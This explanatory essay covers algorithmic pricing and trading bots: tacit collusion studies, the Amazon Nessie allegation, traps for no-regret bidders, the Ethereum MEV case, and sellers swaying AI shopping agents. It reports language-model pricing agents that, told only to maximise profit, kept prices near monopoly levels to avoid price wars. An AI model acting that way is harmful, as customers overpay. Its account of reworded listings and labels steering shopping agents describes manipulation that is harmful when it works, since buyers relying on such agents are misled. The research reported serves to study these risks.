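Two rival bots pricing the same product may undercut each other until neither seller earns much. They may also keep prices high, in which case customers overpay and a seller who charges a little less can win many of them. The outcome depends on how the bots learn, what information they have and who else is selling.

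Prices can also soar because nobody considered how two simple rules would combine. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes working out their pricing rules by checking the prices every day. Once a day, one seller's bot set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the other bot set its price at 1.270589 times the first bot's new price.

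Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 each day, a rise of nearly 27%. At that rate, the higher price took eight days to climb from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93. A book that started at $135 would reach that peak in about 51 days. The prices dropped to $106.23 and $134.97 after someone noticed.

The first seller presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that the second didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a price well above the first seller's.

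He and his friends could predict both prices to several digits and wondered how to exploit this, but he doesn't report that anyone did. The bots only offered to sell, whereas the robot in Oslo also bought at its inflated prices. When a shop's bot charges too much, a person can profit only by selling the same thing to a real customer for less. Here, used copies were already available from $35.54.

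### Learning to punish a price cut

The booksellers' bots followed fixed rules. Bots that learn can keep prices high for longer through tacit collusion, which means keeping profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price.

A simulated market shows why a seller might not cut its price. Calvano and three other economists used it in 2020 to study Q-learning bots, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used it to study language models. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each. The cheaper seller gets more customers, but some people prefer the other product. The table shows profits per round, calculated from the market's demand formula.

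| Situation | Your price | Rival's price | Your profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge the most profitable joint price | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| You undercut | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.17 | $19.99 |
| You raise your price alone | $1.92 | $1.47 | $11.80 | $36.79 |

When both sellers charge $1.92 instead of the competitive price of $1.47, customers pay 31% more per item and buy 23% fewer items, while each seller's profit rises by half. A seller that then undercuts its rival earns an extra $7.42 in the first round. But if the rival responds with the competitive price in the next round, each seller earns $11.46 less than at the high price, which is more than the undercutting seller gained.

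A Q-learning bot can learn to stop cutting prices without understanding why. Its estimate of a price cut's value includes both the immediate profit and the profit it expects later. If the rival tends to answer cuts with cuts, the expected later profit is low, so the estimate falls and the bot stops cutting. Meanwhile, the rival's bot is learning how to respond by the same method. Fish and colleagues report that the bots in Calvano's study ended up with strategies that resembled punishment, in which they answered a price cut with low prices and then returned to high prices over several rounds.

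These results may not apply well to real shops. Fish and colleagues point out that Q-learning bots need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing, and cites work in which Q-learning bots that experimented enough did not collude.

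Other learning methods usually lead to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven methods in every possible combination in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive price, though some were extremely slow. When neither bot used its rival's prices to work out what other choices would have earned, the typical pairing took about 600,000 rounds, or 68 years if the bots changed their prices once an hour.

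### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 paper by Assad and three colleagues on German petrol stations. According to a summary in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), stations' profit margins rose after they adopted algorithmic pricing, but only where all their local competitors had adopted it too. If the software had simply helped each station set better prices, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. The pattern therefore suggests that the algorithms weakened competition between stations and that drivers paid more as a result.

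The study can't show how the algorithms did this. The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. But the result suggests that one station keeping its old methods was enough to prevent the increase.

### Language models that fear price wars

Language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or explaining that the competitor was a computer.

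The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that depended on details of their instructions. When the instructions repeated that the agent should not harm profitability, profits came close to those of a monopolist owning both firms. Prices were substantially lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. According to a 2026 revision of the paper, the main results also hold with the more capable GPT-5.2.

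Part of the reason was that the agents tried to avoid price wars. They mentioned price wars in 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in their notes, and 221 of those mentions were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one. To test whether the notes mattered, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence, such as one advising against drastic price drops. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But explicit mentions of avoiding price wars were rare, so this may be only part of the explanation.

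Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such high prices break down. They ran their agents on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and told the patient ones to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning bot that is still learning | 8% |
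| One patient agent and a Q-learning bot that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One large and one small version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers often lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not; the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and it took five sellers to bring them close to the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found that high prices also survived when the two firms used different pricing agents. Customers therefore can't assume that sellers will compete just because they use different software.

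Prices also depend on what the agents can see. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw every past price, including the rival's, kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects of the changes the researchers tried one at a time.

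A language model can also lead a simple bot to raise its prices. In one run, the bot raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the language model matched the bot's price, so the two split the customers. Because the bot still made sales, it kept raising its price, and the model followed. By round 21, both were charging the highest price allowed, and their gains came entirely from customers.

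### Traders that hold back

Something similar can happen in financial markets, where placing a cautious order is like a shop keeping its price high. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth more than its price. If both buy aggressively, the price rises quickly, leaving little profit. They earn more together if both buy moderately, although each would do even better by buying more while the other holds back.

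In the earlier simulation of traders with private information, Dou and colleagues found that Q-learning traders hold back for one of two reasons. The first is a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade moderately as long as the last price was close to what moderate trading would produce, and aggressively after a large deviation.

To test this, the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single round. It earned more, at the other's expense. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The programs did not respond to tiny price deviations. When the researchers stopped the programs from seeing the last price, the extra profit disappeared, so this profit depended on the programs detecting aggressive trading.

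The price-trigger strategy appeared when there was little random trading and many investors traded on the price alone, without considering what it revealed about the asset. In one such market, the programs scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), but their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. Those profits came mainly from the investors who traded on the price alone.

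The second reason is a shared learning bias, which appears when random trading is heavy or few of those investors are present. Suppose a large order would earn $10 on average and a small one $8. If the large order does badly at first, the program might lower its estimate to $5. It then stops placing large orders and rarely discovers its mistake. If the large order does well and the program raises its estimate to $15, it keeps placing large orders and the estimate drifts back towards $10. Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, and because luck matters more for large orders, the programs become too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The extra profit comes mainly from noise traders.

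The programs behind both results needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, depending on the experiment. At one round per second, even 20 million rounds would take almost eight months, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long. All the programs also used identical algorithms and settings.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Bichler and colleagues also avoid the word, because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

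Brown's objection is strongest for the learning bias, because a program that is too cautious isn't coordinating with anyone, and its rival doesn't react when it trades aggressively. The objection is weaker for the price-trigger strategy, in which the programs do react to each other and the extra profit depends on those reactions. Other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

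An outsider who traded aggressively against the price-trigger programs would face retaliation in the next round. The biased programs didn't retaliate, so an outsider could in principle keep taking part of their profit. However, the researchers tested only a single round of aggressive trading, and the outsider would need to know what the programs know about the asset's value.

Dou and colleagues argue that traders are unlikely to adopt a better algorithm, because the others would respond with better algorithms of their own until hardly any profit was left. This argument applies to traders who already share in the extra profit, but a newcomer has no share to lose and could profit until the others caught up.

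Market makers can also avoid undercutting each other, by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2022), Colliard, Foucault and Lovo simulated Q-learning market makers trading with customers who sometimes knew more about the asset. The programs learned to protect themselves against well-informed customers, but charged more than this protection required. The excess shrank as more market makers competed. Customers pay this excess, and a patient person could earn part of it by posting a slightly better price and waiting.

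### What can an undercutter earn?

Whether undercutting pays depends on how quickly the rival responds and how long the resulting price war lasts. In the market with the $1 products, each round of successful undercutting earns an extra $7.42, and each round of price war costs $11.46. If the price war lasts one round, the undercutter comes out $10.80 ahead when the rival takes three rounds to react, but loses $4.04 when it reacts after one. Bots that check prices every few minutes therefore leave much less room for undercutting than a shop that updates its prices once a week.

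Bichler and colleagues report a contest in which a simple learning program profited by staying one or two price steps below a language model whose strategy was to keep prices high. Over 300 rounds, the program took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit. The model kept its price high for about 200 rounds before abandoning that strategy, after which both prices fell. In this case, the program gained at the model's expense, while customers got a lower price than the model was charging.

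Language models can also do the undercutting. When they set prices from summaries of their own results, they took 71–72% of the combined profit against four kinds of slower-learning bot over 2,000 rounds. The bots were still experimenting and often charged too much. The advantage largely disappeared against bots that could use the rival's price to work out what every other choice would have earned.

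A person might be able to do the same. The researchers found that they could closely reproduce the language model's prices with a simple rule that mostly repeats what it did before, favours prices that have recently made money, and only rarely tries higher ones. Someone with a spreadsheet could follow a rule like this, although the researchers didn't test a person, and doing 2,000 rounds by hand would be tedious.

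### Steering a rival's algorithm

A seller who knows exactly how a rival's bot responds to prices can make more profit than it would by undercutting the bot. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, designed a program that learns a bot's responses by experimenting. It tries different prices, records how the bot responds to each combination, and uses the resulting map to search for the most profitable repeating sequence of prices.

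The researchers tested the program on three Q-learning bots from earlier studies, each in the market it was designed for. The bots had finished training and no longer changed their strategies. In the table, the attacker first tries to maximise its own profit and then tries to raise both firms' profits. Prices run from 0 to 1 and costs are zero.

| Rival bot | Attack: rival's profit | Attack: attacker's profit | Steering: profit of each |
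|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart's | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Klein's | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano's | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

The attack takes most of its profit from the rival. Against Tesauro and Kephart's bot, for example, the attacker leads the bot to a high price, then charges slightly less and gets every customer. The bot's owner will eventually notice that it is selling nothing and retrain it or switch it off. Rocher and colleagues found that retraining restored the rival's profits. When the two sides kept attacking and retraining in turn, profits slowly declined overall.

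Steering avoids this by giving the rival a reason not to change its bot. The attacker sets prices that lead the bot into a pattern that is profitable for both firms, without any agreement or the rival's knowledge. Customers pay for both firms' profits. Against Tesauro and Kephart's bot, the combined profit is 0.600 either way, so only the division between the firms changes.

Attacking a rival's bot earns a large profit until the rival intervenes, while steering it earns a smaller but lasting one. If the attacker earned nothing after the intervention, the attack would have to last more than half the time to beat steering against Tesauro and Kephart's bot, and more than 70% of the time against Calvano's. Any profit after the intervention would lower both thresholds.

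The stated aim of steering is to maximise the average of the two firms' profits, but against Klein's and Calvano's bots the attack produced a higher average than steering did. The steering results are exactly equal for both firms, so the program evidently favoured equal shares as well.

The attacker could find the best sequence in 420 to 1,451 rounds, depending on the bot, which is quick by the standards of this research. If both shops changed their prices every hour, this would take two and a half weeks to two months. The attacker would earn uneven profits while it experimented, and real customers don't respond to prices as consistently as simulated ones.

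More sellers make the problem much harder. With 25 possible prices, two sellers can produce 625 combinations, three 15,625 and five nearly ten million. The program succeeded with three sellers, but the researchers say larger markets would need different methods. The rival's bot might also be hard to exploit. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, argue that slightly more complex bots can overcome common objections to algorithmic collusion, including that other players can exploit it. Their bots learn to predict how other bots behave.

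### Project Nessie

A large seller may be able to profit from its rivals' reactions by raising its price first. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon did this with an algorithm code-named Project Nessie. The FTC says the algorithm identified products for which Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow its price increases. Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon* reports the FTC's claim that Amazon made more than $1 billion this way.

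The market with the $1 products shows why such predictions would be valuable. If one seller raises its price from $1.47 to $1.92 and its rival doesn't, the seller's profit falls by $10.49, from $22.29 to $11.80, while the rival's rises to $36.79. If the rival matches the increase in the next round, both earn $33.75. The first seller then makes $11.46 more per round than at the old price, so a single round recovers its loss. If the rival doesn't follow, the first seller has only lost customers to it.

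If the FTC is right, shoppers paid more at both Amazon and the stores that followed its price increases, and those stores profited too. Their bots would have been easy to predict, but their owners would have had little reason to fix them. A small seller could hardly copy Amazon's method, because other shops have no reason to follow a small seller's price increase. The seller could instead offer the same product for less, as long as the other stores didn't match that price.

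Amazon disputes this account. When details of the allegation became public in 2023, the company said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. It also said the project hadn't worked as intended and that it had scrapped Nessie years earlier. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the whole lawsuit, arguing that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had failed to identify any harm to consumers.

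No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some claims by states that had joined it (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the pricing project, according to Law360, a legal news service.

The trial was due in October 2026, but Chun moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Amazon and the FTC have since argued over whether to keep that date, because a delay in a separate California case could affect it (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Both sides filed further arguments on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. Chun will decide the case without a jury. The case also covers Amazon's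 rules for other sellers on its site, which the FTC and the states say cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

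## Can bidding bots be outplayed in automated auctions?

A shop can steer a rival's pricing bot only through its own prices. A seller who runs an auction has more control over the bidding bots, because the seller decides who wins and what they pay, and can therefore choose the results that a bot learns from if it learns from past auctions.

### Regret and no-regret learning

Researchers often judge a learning bidder by its regret, which is the gap between what it earned and what the best single bid would have earned over the same rounds:

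regret = (total profit from the best fixed bid) − (the bot's total profit).

Suppose a bot earns $60 over 100 auctions, while the best fixed bid, $3 every time, would have earned $75. The bot's regret is the $15 difference, or 15 cents per auction. A no-regret algorithm keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of auctions, whatever the other side does. If total regret is $150 after 10,000 auctions, the average has fallen to 1.5 cents per auction.

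In the Left-or-Right game described earlier, this is enough to protect a bot. Whatever the opponent played, either always picking Left or always picking Right would have at least broken even. A no-regret bot therefore breaks even too, apart from a loss per round that shrinks towards zero.

In an auction, both sides can gain from a sale. The seller can take a larger share of that gain and still leave the bot with no regret.

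### Free at first, expensive later

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) worked out how much a seller can earn from such a bot. Their main result covers algorithms they call mean-based, which include several standard ones. A mean-based algorithm keeps a running total of what each bid has earned, or would have earned, and almost never picks a bid whose total is far behind another's. If a bid trails by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the algorithm picks that bid with probability at most γ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

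In the paper's example, expressed here in dollars, a bot bids for the same advertising slot 1,200 times. The slot is worth $1 to the advertiser in half the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in the remaining quarter. The bot knows the value before it bids and keeps separate totals for each value.

A seller that charges a fixed price can earn at most $1,200, by selling every slot at $1, half of them at $2 or a quarter at $4.

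Now suppose the seller lets the bot either bid $4 or stay out. A bot that bids $4 gets the slot for free in the first 600 rounds and pays the full $4 in the last 600.

| Value of the slot | Rounds | Slots won for free | Slots won at $4 | Total paid | Bot's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 600 | 300 | 100 | $400 | $0 |
| $2 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $600 | $0 |
| $4 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $600 | $600 |

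When the slot is worth $2, the bot makes $300 in the free rounds and then loses $2 on every purchase. Its running total for bidding $4 stays above zero until the last round, so it keeps buying. When the slot is worth $1, it loses $3 on every purchase, so the total reaches zero after round 800 and the bot stops buying.

The seller collects $1,600, a third more than it would at the best fixed price. The bot makes $600, but would have made $1,200 if it had stopped buying as soon as it had to pay. It still has no regret, because regret compares its profit only with that of bidders that never change their bid.

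The seller can take almost all of the $2,400 that the slots are worth by offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. It doesn't need to know how often the advertiser has each value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based bidders, whose values all follow the same pattern.

Braverman and colleagues argue that the need to stop bidding once the price rises above the slot's value is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A bidder who has just had 600 good rounds can't easily tell whether a run of bad ones is temporary or will continue.

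The trap requires the bot to bid more than the slot is worth, which an advertiser could forbid. Even then, the seller can do better than with a fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later. In the example, the bot may bid $1 or $2 and pays what it bids. A $2 bid always wins, but a $1 bid wins only after round 400.

When the slot is worth $4, the bot makes $2 from each $2 bid, starting from the first round. A $1 bid would make $3, but only from round 401, and the total profit from bidding $1 doesn't catch up until the last round. The bot therefore keeps paying $2 for slots it could have had for $1. The seller earns $1,400 in total, less than with the free slots but more than the $1,200 from a fixed price.

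### How can a bot protect itself?

The bot in the first example could have learned from its own behaviour. After round 800 it no longer bought slots worth $1, but it still bought slots worth $2. If it had also stopped buying the $2 slots, it would have avoided 100 purchases that each lost $2.

Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes this comparison. In the long run, it earns on average at least about as much as it would have with any fixed bid, or by bidding as if the slot were worth less. They proved that a seller facing this algorithm cannot earn more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

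*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studied a safeguard for repeated games in general. It uses swap regret, which measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. For the auction bot, a choice is a complete plan covering all three values. In the last 400 rounds, its plan was to bid unless the slot was worth $1. Replacing this with a plan to bid only when the slot was worth $4 would have saved it $200, so its swap regret was $200 even though its ordinary regret was zero.

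If a learner has no swap regret, its opponent can't earn more on average than it would by announcing its most profitable mix of moves in advance. Across all the rounds in which the learner made a particular choice, that choice must have been the best reply to the opponent's mix of moves, or very close to it. The opponent could therefore have announced that mix in advance and earned about as much. This holds for every choice the learner makes. In the example, the opponent's best announcement is a fixed price, which earns $1 a round.

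This caps the opponent's gain but doesn't remove it. A seller with no competitors can still charge the bot a high fixed price, as it could charge a perfectly rational buyer, but it can no longer make extra profit from knowing how the bot learns.

### Do advertising auctions work this way?

Advertisers seem to bid roughly as no-regret learners would. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which found that most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning. The researchers had to infer what a click was worth to each bidder, so the study shows only that the bids are consistent with such learning at some plausible value. It also doesn't show that the bidders used mean-based algorithms, which the trap requires.

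The companies that run these auctions can also adjust them. Search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum bids. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the minimum bid changes over time even when only one advertiser wants a keyword, such as the name of its own start-up.

A US antitrust case provides firmer evidence. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had raised the price of search advertisements by changing its auctions. One change raised the runner-up's score in the ranking, which increased what the winner had to pay. A person bidding by hand would have paid the same increase as a bot, so this is evidence of Google's power over prices, not of Google exploiting the way bots learn.

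Setting a trap by giving away advertising space for months would also be expensive and conspicuous. A falling minimum bid is a more plausible trap because it would look like an ordinary price cut.

Many advertisers no longer choose individual bids. They set a budget and a target, such as an average cost per sale, and software places the bids, often software owned by the company that runs the auction. Such a target can create a similar weakness even if the software doesn't learn, because money saved on one purchase becomes available for the next.

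Suppose an advertiser tells its bot to get as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $10. If the first sale costs $4, the bot can pay up to $16 for the second and still meet the target. An ad seller that knows the target could set a minimum price of $16 for the second slot and collect $20 for the two. The advertiser would see an average of exactly $10 and have no obvious reason to complain. A bot that refused to pay more than $10 for any one sale would turn down the second slot.

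A rival advertiser might be able to drain a bot's budget where the winner pays the next-highest bid, even though it can't set minimum bids. Suppose a bot will pay up to $2 a click and has $100 a day to spend. If the next-highest bid is $1, it gets 100 clicks. If a rival bids $1.90, the bot pays $1.90 a click and runs out of money after 52 clicks. The rival pays nothing for those clicks and can then buy the rest of the day's clicks for $1 each.

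This works only if the rival has a good estimate of the bot's limit. If the bot would pay only $1.80, the rival wins the click and pays $1.80 for it. The method also fails in auctions where winners pay their own bid, because the rival's bid then doesn't directly change what the bot pays.

In each of these examples, the person who profits either runs the auction or competes in it every day. The best-known case of outsiders beating bidding bots comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone can take a turn at running part of the market.

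### Competing for a place in the queue

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network that records transactions in batches called blocks. The order of transactions within a block matters because each purchase of a token raises the price for the next buyer. Transactions are usually visible to everyone before they are added to a block.

Sandwich bots exploit this by trading immediately before and after someone else's order. In an invented example, a token costs $10, and every 1,000 tokens bought or sold moves the price by 20 cents. A customer orders 1,000 tokens, expecting to pay an average of $10.10. A bot buys 1,000 first at that average price, so the customer pays an average of $10.30. The bot then sells its tokens for an average of $10.30 and makes $200 before fees, which is the extra amount the customer paid.

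Many bots look for the same orders, so a transaction's place in the sequence is for sale. The *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), filed in the Ethereum case described below, summarises the indictment's account of the process. The bots send bundles of trades to block builders. Each builder assembles the most profitable block it can and offers a payment to the validator, the participant randomly selected by the network to add the next block. Anyone can become a validator by depositing 32 ether, Ethereum's currency.

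About 90% of validators used a program called MEV-Boost for this auction. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the most that anyone can earn by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. With MEV-Boost, the validator can see how much each block pays but not the trades inside it. After the validator signs a summary of the block, a go-between called a relay releases the contents. If validators could see the trades earlier, they could take the profitable ones for themselves.

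### Twelve seconds in April 2023

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way around this protection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, they planned for months and learned how their targets traded.

On 2 April 2023, the two brothers placed eight orders as bait. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots last year* quotes the indictment's claim that they knew these orders would attract the bots. The bots prepared a sandwich trade around each order, spending about $25 million in total on the first half of the trades.

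The brothers were also acting as a validator. They sent the relay a signed summary containing false data, and a flaw in the relay's software made it release the block's contents anyway. They then replaced the bait with sales of tokens they already owned, the same tokens the bots were buying.

The invented example shows why this was so costly. The bot buys 1,000 tokens at an average of $10.10 and expects the customer to push the price up further. If someone sells 1,000 tokens instead, the price falls back to $10 and the bot sells its own for an average of only $9.90, losing $200 rather than making $200.

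The bots in the real case had bought so much relative to what was for sale that the brothers could sell at hugely inflated prices. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that prosecutors gave the jury an example in which a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. The exchange took about 12 seconds and left the bots with tokens that the indictment called "effectively worthless".

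Prosecutors said the tokens were particularly hard to trade, but the brothers' lawyers said they were available on many exchanges. Both could be true, because a token that sells easily elsewhere can still be scarce in the pool where a bot buys it.

### How much came from the bots' predictability?

The plan depended on the bots' predictability. The brothers knew which orders the bots would surround with their own trades and which tokens they would buy, so they could own those tokens in advance. They could also count on a bot to pay $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of tokens, because it was programmed to buy tokens it could sell back moments later for slightly more.

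But the bots' predictability alone would probably have earned the brothers nothing that day. If the block had gone through as the bots arranged it, the bots would have sandwiched the eight bait orders like any others, and the brothers would have lost money on every one.

According to the indictment, the bots' owners had also planned for a broken sandwich by including conditions in their bundles meant to cancel the first purchase unless the bait order and the final sale followed immediately. The brothers' lawyers noted that these conditions should have prevented the losses, and that the indictment never explained why they didn't. Whatever the reason, the brothers could swap the trades only because the relay had released the block to them too early.

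The flaw would have been worth little without the bots, since an ordinary block rarely contains $25 million of purchases at inflated prices. It therefore makes no sense to split the $25 million between the flaw and the bots' predictability.

An older case gives a rough idea of what someone could earn without the flaw. The same defence filing cites a 2021 CoinDesk story about a trader who made $250,000 by "poisoning" bots that traded ahead of other people's orders. MEV-Boost didn't exist until September 2022, so the trader can't have exploited a flaw in it. The trader made a hundredth of what the brothers did, although one case can't show what was typical.

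The flaw was also easier to fix than the sandwich bot's weakness. Developers have since patched it, but a sandwich bot must respond to other people's orders to make money. Its owner can only make it more careful about which orders it responds to and how much it risks on each.

Software placed the trades, but the brothers came up with the idea and found the flaw themselves. They were skilled programmers who spent months preparing for a single opportunity, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary trader would do.

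### Why the judge acquitted them

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related offences, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and called the scheme the first of its kind. The trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict.

Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. Chowdhary reports that the relay never checked the false data, so Clarke found that the data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The money-laundering charge also failed, because without fraud there were no criminal proceeds to launder.

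This reasoning depends on a narrow technical point, that the relay did not check the data. If it had, and the brothers had found a way to fool the check, their false statement would have affected what the relay did. This carelessness made their plan possible and also helped them legally.

Prosecutors had also argued more broadly that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave as a legitimate one, according to a brief supporting the brothers from the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance. On this view, the brothers deceived the other participants simply by taking the role and then abusing it.

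The brief objected that validators make no such promise. They agree to no terms of use, and the network relies on financial rewards and penalties to guide their behaviour. The brief contrasted this with spoofing cases on regulated exchanges, where traders accept rules that require every order to be genuine, and so break a promise when they place orders they intend to cancel.

Clarke took a similar view. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", and noted that it lacks the safeguards of regulated markets. She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but did not think that was enough for fraud. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that lawyers in the industry welcomed this part of the decision, because one had feared that prosecutors would otherwise be able to impose their own code of conduct on validators.

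She also compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who manipulated the price of a token in 2022 to borrow against it on the platform Mango Markets. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), he borrowed more than $100 million, nearly everything the platform held. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 a judge set the verdict aside at his request. Toon describes the judge's reasoning as similar to Clarke's.

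The acquittal does not make it legal to exploit bots in this way, because Clarke decided only that the trial evidence could not support the charges prosecutors had chosen. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke declined to judge whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. The Norwegian judges who cleared the two Oslo traders had gone further by considering whether outplaying a robot deserved punishment at all.

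## Can people take advantage of AI agents that shop, sell and negotiate?

Agents built on language models now shop, run small stores and negotiate. A person can influence them with ordinary words, such as an extra sentence in a product description, whereas the Peraire-Bueno brothers needed months of preparation and a software flaw to beat the sandwich bots.

### What makes an agent pick a product?

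For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product from a page of similar ones. They showed each model nearly 4,000 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

The researchers then fitted a formula in which the chance that an agent picks a product is proportional to exp(u). For Claude Sonnet 4,

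u = −1.62 × ln(price) + 1.06 (if the product has an "Overall Pick" label) + terms for position, rating, reviews and the product itself.

The label multiplies exp(u) by e^1.06, or about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance of selection to 24%. Multiplying the price by exp(1.06/1.62) = 1.92 cancels this effect, so a seller with the label could charge 92% more and sell just as many.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
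|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label: a 10% chance becomes | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" label: a 10% chance becomes | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating 0.1 higher: a 10% chance becomes | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price rise that the "Overall Pick" label offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that moving from the second row to the top row offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |

Trusting the "Overall Pick" label can be reasonable. The labels in the experiment were random, but the agents had no evidence of that, and a real marketplace may have good reasons for its endorsement. Favouring a product because of its position is harder to justify. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom-right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The effect persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore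 position did little to reduce it.

Sellers can't give themselves the label, but they can rewrite their product descriptions. The researchers had an agent choose among eight products 200 times. They then had a second model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and repeated the 200 trials. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

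Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. A few had large effects, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini. The best results from many attempts are usually partly due to luck, so a seller should expect smaller effects. But the seller could run the same test privately and publish only the rewrites that work.

### The price of a sentence

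Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller could charge after adding one sentence to a product's listing. They showed AI agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added the sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If this happened when $100 headphones reached $115, the sentence was worth a 15% price increase.

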